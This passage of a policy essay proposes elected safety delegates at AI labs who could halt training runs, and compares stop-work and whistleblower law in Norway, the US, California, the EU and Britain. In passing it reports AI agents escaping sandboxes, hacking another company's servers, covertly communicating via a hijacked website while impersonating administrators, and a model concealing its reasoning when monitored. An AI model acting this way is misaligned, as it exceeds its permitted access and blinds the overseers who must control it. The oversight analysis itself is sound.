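AI researchers have far more bargaining power than most employees. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described a revolt led by elite researchers that was reshaping OpenAI and Anthropic. The newsletter version, *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026), called them some of the most highly paid and sought-after scientists in the world, and suggested that any deal the companies struck with the Trump administration, or with one another, would also have to satisfy their top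 scientists. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), published the same day, 2 October, reported a staff victory documented in internal Slack messages.

News of the three dismissals had broken only a day earlier. Researchers can evidently have great influence as a group and still be easy to fire individually. Much of that influence also seems to belong to a few stars, and colleagues might well elect someone less famous as their delegate.

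A dismissed researcher can at least find another job. In January 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines told its staff that it had fired Barret Zoph for "unethical conduct", according to a report cited by Fortune (2026). OpenAI hired him anyway, and an executive there told staff that the company did not share those concerns. A rival might be less eager to hire someone known for stopping training runs, and even if it hired them, the old company would have lost its delegate.

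Bargaining power would help most if colleagues were willing to use it for the delegate. Managers would hesitate to fire a delegate if they expected ten senior researchers to leave in protest. But this depends on the researchers agreeing with the halt. If they thought it was foolish, they could put the same pressure on the delegate, and the 2023 revolt at OpenAI shows how strong that pressure can be.

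### What a delegate would not see

A delegate who sits with one team may miss what another team knows, as happened at OpenAI with the agents' message board. Labs have good reasons to restrict access to some work, since each additional person with access to a model's weights is another person thieves could target. A delegate would need to know what other teams' tests and monitoring had found, but wouldn't need access to the weights.

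OpenAI's arrangements for outside evaluators suggest how much a lab will show to people who check its work. In September, Altman promised them "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first phase, with four organisations taking part. One of them will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert the company's controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

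The evaluators Apollo and METR have substantial access to OpenAI's work in some respects. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that give Apollo selected checkpoints, training data and records of flagged behaviour. METR can examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.

Access to people is much narrower. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.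 OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Such terms may be tolerable for a visiting evaluator, but a delegate could not work under them, because a delegate would often first learn of a problem from a worried colleague. As an employee, the delegate could already have that conversation, but would probably lack the evaluators' access to other teams' checkpoints and monitoring records. A delegate who heard about a problem could therefore ask the evaluators to check whether it is real.

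The delegate may also learn of important decisions too late, since even Anthropic's board normally hears about development decisions afterwards. A delegate who learned of a training run on its second day could still stop it without much harm done, but learning a day late that the company had published a model's weights would be useless. Norwegian companies have often involved offshore delegates too late despite a legal duty to consult them, so a similar duty for AI companies would probably need a deadline.

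AI agents make this harder. Senator Blumenthal's office described agents that took over a website and used it to communicate with one another for weeks. Outside researchers found that these agents may also have impersonated the site's administrators and used anonymity tools to hide their activity.

Colleagues can warn a delegate only about what they notice, and they will notice less as AI agents do more of the research. Reading the agents' logs may not solve this problem. The senator's letter says GPT-6 Astra showed signs of concealing its thinking when it knew someone was monitoring it.

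### Rights a delegate would need

A statute could give delegates the following rights. The details are illustrative.

| Right | A workable version | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results and monitoring alerts | The delegate gets them when managers do, and reads them in a secure room | The company runs few tests, or the model conceals what it is doing |
| Early notice | Five working days before a large training run, an internal deployment or a release, which cannot start without it | Managers divide one large decision into many small ones |
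| Paid time | One day a week, and full time for the senior delegate | Managers promote colleagues who spent that day on research |
| Outside advice | A technical adviser whom the delegates choose and the authority vets | Most qualified people work for a lab or hope to |
| Secure contact with the authority | A channel that the company cannot read | Managers guess who made the call |

Paid time is the easiest of these to provide. If a lab had 40 delegates who each spent one day a week on the role, their time would equal that of eight full-time employees. At $1 million a year per full-time employee, that would cost $8 million a year, a little over half the cost of idling 100,000 chips for three days in the earlier example. The delegates should spend some of this time together. If OpenAI's teams had had delegates who met every week in the early summer of 2026, one might have mentioned the message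 board to another who was worried about the hacking tests.

Secure contact matters most if a company behaves as Korbak says OpenAI did. The law would have to override any confidentiality agreement that blocked it, but only for disclosures to the authority and the approved adviser. That limit would reduce the risk of leaks and let the company object to an adviser in advance, instead of accusing the delegate of misconduct later.

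The right to early notice would be the most intrusive, because labs start many experiments and often change their plans. Requiring five days' notice of every small run would slow research without helping anyone. The law could exempt routine experiments below a set amount of computing power if the agents involved had no new tools or network access. In an emergency, such as a repair to a model's safeguards, the company could act first and tell the delegate the same day.

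A statute could remove most of a delegate's risk of being fired and much of the financial conflict of interest, and it could give delegates access to other teams' work. It would do less to stop colleagues from resenting a delegate or a manager from quietly promoting someone else. The hardest obstacle is technical, because delegates with a right to see the monitoring alerts would still be poorly informed if the monitoring software missed what the AI agents do. Delegates could not test that software in one day a week, so the outside authority would need to test it for them.

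## Which law could create the role and who would rule after a stop

No country where a frontier lab trains its models is known to have a law creating such delegates, or an authority ready to rule on their decisions to stop work. Norway comes closest, because its rules on safety delegates already apply to AI companies.

### An AI office in Norway

An AI company with five or more employees in Norway must normally have a safety delegate, who holds the section 6-3 power to stop work. A smaller company can do without one, but Arbeidstilsynet requires a written agreement, signed by every employee, on how the company will handle safety instead.

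The delegate could protect colleagues from ordinary dangers. In a data centre, they could stop electricians from working on live equipment. If the only safe remedy was to cut the power to a row of servers, any training run on them would stop too. If researchers were testing a model's laboratory instructions on real pathogens, the delegate could halt the experiment. They might even be able to protect staff who review violent material produced by a model, since, as with asbestos, the harm may appear long after a short exposure.

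The delegate could not stop an agent from breaking into another company's server, or block a dangerous release, if the staff were safe. A model that threatened everyone would threaten employees too, but the delegate could act only if they believed the danger was already present. A labour inspector, probably with no training in AI, would then rule on the stop. The power would presumably apply only within the country, so a delegate in Oslo could not halt a run that colleagues control from San Francisco.

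### The American right to refuse

Federal law gives most American workers a right to stop their own work in some emergencies, but no right to stop a colleague's. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). At an appliance factory in Marion, Ohio, maintenance workers had to clear fallen objects from a mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor. In June 1974, one fell through the screen and died. Twelve days later, a foreman ordered two others, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, to work on a section of the old screen. When they refused, the company sent them home without pay for the last six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

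The court unanimously upheld the federal rule that protected them, partly because the rule was limited. Employees who rely on it cannot order the employer to fix the hazard or to "clear the dangerous workplace of others". They also risk dismissal if a judge later finds they acted unreasonably or in bad faith.

OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, guidance from the federal workplace regulator, sets four conditions for refusing work. The worker must ask the employer to remove the danger, where possible, and must genuinely believe the danger is imminent. A reasonable person would have to agree there is a real danger of death or serious injury, and there must be too little time for an inspection. An engineer who refused to launch a training run for fear the model might attack another company would not meet these conditions, because the engineer would be in no danger.

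Congress has given transport workers broader rights to refuse work. According to OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks*, seamen and truck drivers may refuse work that they reasonably fear would seriously injure members of the public. Railway employees may refuse to authorise the use of track or equipment that presents an imminent danger. A similar rule could protect an AI engineer who declines to certify that a sandbox is secure, though management could still ask someone else to do so.

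### Why federal inspectors need a judge

OSHA's inspectors can't close a dangerous workplace themselves. The Secretary of Labor must ask a federal court for an order under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers* reproduces. If the judge acts without first notifying the employer, the order lasts five days at most. Employees at risk, or their representative, can sue the secretary for arbitrarily failing to ask for an order.

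Congress considered a stronger power in 1970 and rejected it. According to the Whirlpool judgment, a House bill would have let officials shut all or part of a plant for up to five days, and a Senate bill for up to 72 hours. Opponents did not want officials to disrupt a business so drastically without a judge's approval. The House bill's sponsor gave way, predicting that a court could act within minutes.

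This is an awkward precedent for AI delegates, because the three-day halt described earlier would give an employee the same 72 hours that Congress refused to give its own inspectors. But Congress does let federal mine inspectors order everyone out of an area in imminent danger without going to court.

Ordinary enforcement is far too slow for an AI lab. After the death at Whirlpool, the government proposed a $600 penalty and required the company to remove the hazard immediately. A review commission upheld the citation nearly five years later and gave the company another six months to fix the problem.

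### Walkouts, supervisors and staff committees

Employees who walk out together have somewhat more protection. The U.S. *National Labor Relations Act* protects joint action for "mutual aid or protection", which includes striking over unsafe conditions. Unions often promise not to strike while a contract is in force. Under section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947 (*29 U.S.C. § 143*), employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" at their own workplace are not on strike, so they do not break that promise.

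The exception applies only while the danger lasts. In *Gateway Coal Co. v. Mine Workers* (1974), miners refused to work under foremen accused of falsifying air-flow records. The U.S. Supreme Court found that once the foremen were off the job pending an arbitrator's decision, no safety issue remained and a judge could order the miners back to work.

Section 502 would do little for AI researchers. No American frontier lab is known to have a union contract with a no-strike promise, and a model that is dangerous to outsiders does not make the researchers' own workplace dangerous.

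The National Labor Relations Act also excludes supervisors, whom it defines broadly. Anyone who uses independent judgement to assign work to other employees, or whose recommendations influence promotions, may count as one. A research lead with four junior colleagues could therefore have no protection under the act, even if they understand a training run better than anyone else. A company might also argue that the power to halt work makes a delegate a supervisor. That argument looks weak, because a supervisor must act in the employer's interest, but a new statute could explicitly rule it out.

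A company that created delegates voluntarily might also violate the National Labor Relations Act, which forbids employers to dominate or fund a "labor organization". That term can include a staff committee that deals with management about working conditions. Congress wrote the ban in 1935, when many companies were setting up unions they controlled to keep independent ones out. In 1992 the National Labor Relations Board, or NLRB, applied the ban to "action committees" at the company Electromation.

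FindLaw's *Employee Participation Programs Put Employers At Risk* describes a similar 1998 ruling against EFCO Corporation, where a manager sat on the safety committee and set its agenda. The committee could lawfully report and correct hazards, but it was unlawful for it to review safety policies and make proposals for management to accept or reject.

A stronger committee may be legally safer than a weaker one. According to the same article, a company may authorize a committee to carry out its own proposals if managers are in the minority and have no veto. By that reasoning, a delegate who can halt a training run might be lawful where an adviser whom managers can overrule is not. A delegate concerned only with danger to the public might escape the ban, because that danger is not a working condition. But a company that paid for delegates' training and gave them a day a week for the role would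 still be taking a legal risk, which Congress could remove.

### What a state could do

A state could create the role without waiting for Congress, but federal law limits what it may require. In *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may not add its own workplace-safety rules on an issue that a federal standard already covers, unless the federal government has approved the state's plan for regulating workplace safety. The case concerned Illinois's licences for workers at hazardous waste sites. Illinois required crane operators to have 4,000 hours of experience, or about 500 working days, while the federal rule required three days in the field. The court applied this limit even though Illinois's laws were also meant to protect the public.

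LexPlug's *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* describes the test for federal preemption as whether a state law "directly, substantially, and specifically" regulates an issue for which a federal standard is in effect. No federal workplace standard appears to cover training AI models, so a state law on escaped agents might well survive.

That argument matters less in California, which has had an approved plan since 1973. According to OSHA's *California State Plan*, the plan covers private employers throughout the state, with exceptions such as shipbuilding and work inside secure military bases. The exception for bases could matter if a lab moved sensitive model training onto one. California has also used the plan to write its own rules, including the refinery rule that lets the operator in charge of a unit shut it down.

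That rule shows how a Californian law on AI delegates might fare. The state strengthened its refinery standards after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, which endangered 19 workers and led about 15,000 residents to seek medical attention. A workplace rule can therefore protect nearby residents as well as staff.

But the Western States Petroleum Association sued in 2019, claiming among other things that the National Labor Relations Act overrode the standard, according to the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *Refinery and chemical plants* (2026). In a 2024 settlement, the state agreed to propose changes. Under the proposed changes, an employer could satisfy the rules on participation by giving notice of a safety review and considering what participating workers said. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management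 for Petroleum Refineries* (2025) would also restrict "employee representative" to an employee on the site, while the department's existing definition can include the union itself.

The agreed changes don't appear to touch the stop-work procedures. But the settlement did not resolve the industry's main federal argument, which an AI company could use against a state law that set out how employees elect delegates. Although managers can't abolish a legal stop-work power on their own, their trade association can sue to pressure the state into reopening the rule. The refinery workers' union has sponsored a bill, SB 966, to write the original terms into statute so that regulators cannot weaken them.

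### Federal moves against state AI laws

A federal AI law could also override a California one. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and as of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have overridden state AI laws.

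In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would adopt the main elements of SB 53 and of similar laws in New York and Illinois, and then override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". Khan (2026) examined the blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and expects years of litigation over that phrase unless Congress defines it precisely.

The wording could decide whether a Californian law on delegates survives. A law that let them stop a training run after an agent escaped would probably address the same risks, and so lose its force. A law limited to employees' own safety would have a better chance, but would leave out most of what makes the role useful.

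Khan's larger concern is that Congress can override state laws on the day a statute takes effect, but federal evaluators would need years to develop some of their methods. In the meantime, companies might face neither a state law nor a working federal one.

A federal statute would still be the best basis for the role, because it could settle the conflicts with labour law and cover every lab in the country. California is a more plausible place to try it first, though some senators are impatient for action on AI. Mills quoted Brian Schatz of Hawaii calling it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until next year.

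### Europe and Britain

EU law doesn't give safety delegates a general power to stop work. The 1989 framework directive on workplace safety protects workers who leave their posts in serious and imminent danger, and lets their representatives appeal to the national authority. Member states may go further, and Sweden and Finland let delegates halt dangerous work, but this power, like Norway's, is meant to protect workers.

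French law covers some dangers outside the workplace. Staff representatives can raise a formal alert if they believe that their company's products or methods seriously threaten public health or the environment. If the employer disagrees or has not responded within a month, they can take the matter to the prefect, the state's local representative. This might apply to some dangers from a model made by Mistral, the Paris AI company, but an alert does not stop any work.

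British law protects employees who take appropriate steps to protect themselves "or other persons" from serious and imminent danger. In 1999 an appeal tribunal applied this to a chef who refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat, so "other persons" can be members of the public. British safety representatives can investigate hazards and complain, but cannot stop work.

Inspectors from Britain's Health and Safety Executive can prohibit an activity at once, without going to court, if it risks serious personal injury. British employers owe a duty of safety to outsiders as well as staff. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so in principle this power could reach a frontier lab. It would not cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

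### Who could rule on a halt

Norwegian employers accept a delegate's power to stop work partly because Havtil can end the stop and employs people who understand wells and cranes. A reviewer for AI would need the legal power to keep work stopped, enough expertise to assess the evidence, and staff who could respond within days.

| Candidate | Legal power | Expertise | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
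| European Commission's AI Office | Can restrict a model's sale in the EU, but may have no power over research before release | Own technical staff and a panel of independent scientists | Months, judging by its first cases |
| CAISI, in the US Commerce Department | Tests models by agreement and cannot stop work | Specialists in testing frontier models, with access to other agencies' security knowledge | Probably days for advice, and weeks for a full evaluation |
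| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models by agreement and cannot stop work | Probably the strongest government team | Probably days for advice, and weeks for a full evaluation |
| Cal/OSHA, California's workplace regulator | Can bar the use of a place or machine that is an imminent hazard to employees | Refineries, chemical plants and other workplaces, but not AI models | A hearing within 24 hours of an employer's request |
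| California's attorney general | Can sue a company for breaching SB 53 | Lawyers, who would have to hire technical advisers | Days at best, if a judge grants an emergency order |

The AI Office has the broadest powers over models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026).

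The Commission's response to the summer's hacking incidents has been slow compared with how quickly a stopped training run would need a ruling. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. By mid-October, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month, more than four months after the disclosure. The comparison is a little unfair, because a formal investigation is a bigger task than a ruling on one halt and the Commission's powers were new.

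The Commission may also lack power over the work that most needs a reviewer, because the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped.

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already works with AI companies, but only by agreement. OpenAI's blueprint would make CAISI's evaluations compulsory before release but would not let CAISI block a release, and Khan notes that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic's rival framework, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

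Giving CAISI legal power would probably be easier than teaching an existing regulator to understand AI models. Khan points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so a government-run assessor might be quicker and more independent than a new industry of private ones. The caseload might also be small. At the general Norwegian rate, about 40 of 200 delegates across five labs would stop work at least once in two years, and they would settle most of those cases. The difficulty would be keeping enough experts on call for the few that remained.

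CAISI's lack of independence is a bigger worry. It belongs to a department whose secretary the president can fire at will, and an administration that wants the labs to keep working could pressure it to lift every halt. Congress could give the head of the reviewing team a fixed term and require the team to publish its reasons for each ruling.

In Britain, the necessary expertise and legal power belong to separate bodies. The AI Security Institute has tested unreleased models from leading labs, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) can prohibit dangerous work. Parliament could let the institute advise HSE inspectors, which might be quicker than creating a new regulator. California could let Cal/OSHA hire outside evaluators, but it would first have to extend the agency's powers, which cover only hazards to employees.

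### If the reviewer is slow

In Norway, a halt continues until the authority rules, so delay hurts the employer. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the evaluators would lose their chance to influence a release if there were a delay.

The Norwegian default could become very expensive. In the earlier example, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, so a two-week review would cost about $67 million. If the halt could avert half of a $10 billion loss, the chance of a real danger would have to be at least 1.3% or so to justify that cost, compared with 0.29% for a three-day halt. Delegates might also hesitate to stop a run if they expected their colleagues to lose two weeks.

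The law could instead keep the halt in force during a review. A duty officer would decide within 24 hours whether any of the work could safely restart, and the full team would have up to three days to decide on the rest. If the team missed that deadline, the halt would continue, but the company could ask a judge to lift it.

American courts might require a quick ruling after a stop. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of the coal industry set hours and wages for everyone else in it, because the law gave regulatory power to private parties. A company would probably make the same objection to a delegate's power to stop work. The best answer is that the delegate only starts a process in which a public official soon decides, but that would be much less convincing after a month without a ruling. The company could also argue that it had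 lost the use of its property without a fair hearing.

### Moving the work, and rivals who keep going

An AI company can copy a training run to another country, whereas an oil company can't move a field out of Norwegian waters. If a model has a trillion weights and a full checkpoint takes up 14 bytes per weight, including the data needed to resume training, the checkpoint would be 14 terabytes. A connection of 100 gigabits per second could send it abroad in about 19 minutes.

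Finding 100,000 free chips at another data centre would take longer, but a company with several large data centres could free them by pausing less urgent work. The law should therefore forbid the company to continue the halted work at any site, including through a subsidiary or a contractor. Congress could do this more easily than California, because many chips are in other states, such as Texas, and a Californian order to a company's staff in San Francisco might not bind a team in Austin.

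Moving a whole lab abroad would be a much bigger step. The company would have to persuade its researchers to go, and it would probably still want American customers. A few short halts a year seem a poor reason to leave, though long, unpredictable halts might be a better reason. The EU can restrict a company's access to its market wherever the company moves, but that power comes too late to stop a dangerous training run.

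Domestic rivals could benefit from a stop even if no company relocated. A two-week halt would use up about a sixth of a 90-day lead. This would be especially perverse if the rivals had the same fault. For example, a delegate might stop a lab's training because agents can escape through a flaw in widely used sandbox software. If the other labs kept training with the same software, the lab that noticed the problem would fall behind and most of the danger would remain.

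The reviewer should be able to warn the other labs and order them to check for the flaw. Competitors who agree among themselves to stop work may break antitrust law, but an official order would avoid this problem because obeying it involves no agreement between the labs. The order would not bind foreign labs, but the reviewer could still warn them.

### Clauses for a workable law

A statute could put the role together from these parts:

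1. **Coverage.** The law applies to any company that trains or internally uses models above a set level of capability or computing power, and to its subsidiaries and contractors.
2. **Election.** Technical staff elect the delegates, and nobody who approves training runs or releases may stand. The role does not make a delegate a supervisor, and the company's payments for it do not count as unlawful support for a labour organisation.
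3. **Grounds.** A delegate may act on a published list of events, or on a reasonable belief that serious harm to anyone is likely.
4. **Extent.** The halt covers no more than the danger requires. Staff may do whatever is needed to shut down safely, save a checkpoint and preserve the logs. Section 13 of the American act makes a similar allowance for people who keep a continuous industrial process ready to restart.
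5. **No transfer.** The company may not continue the halted work with another copy of the model, at another site or through another firm.
6. **Information.** Delegates receive test results and monitoring alerts when managers do, and may share them with the reviewer despite any confidentiality agreement.
7. **Protection.** Delegates owe nothing for an honest mistake, and the company needs outside approval to dismiss one. A halt survives the removal of the delegate who called it.
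8. **Review.** A named authority has technical staff on call, access to the company's systems, and the power to confirm, narrow or lift a halt. It gives a first answer within 24 hours and a reasoned ruling within three days.
9. **Delay.** If the authority misses its deadline, the halt continues and the company may go to court.
10. **Restart.** The authority checks the repair itself before work resumes, instead of accepting a written assurance.
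11. **Notice.** The company reports every halt, including those it settles with the delegate, and the authority warns other labs that may have the same fault.
12. **State law.** A federal statute leaves state protections in force at least until the federal authority has the staff and methods to do its job.
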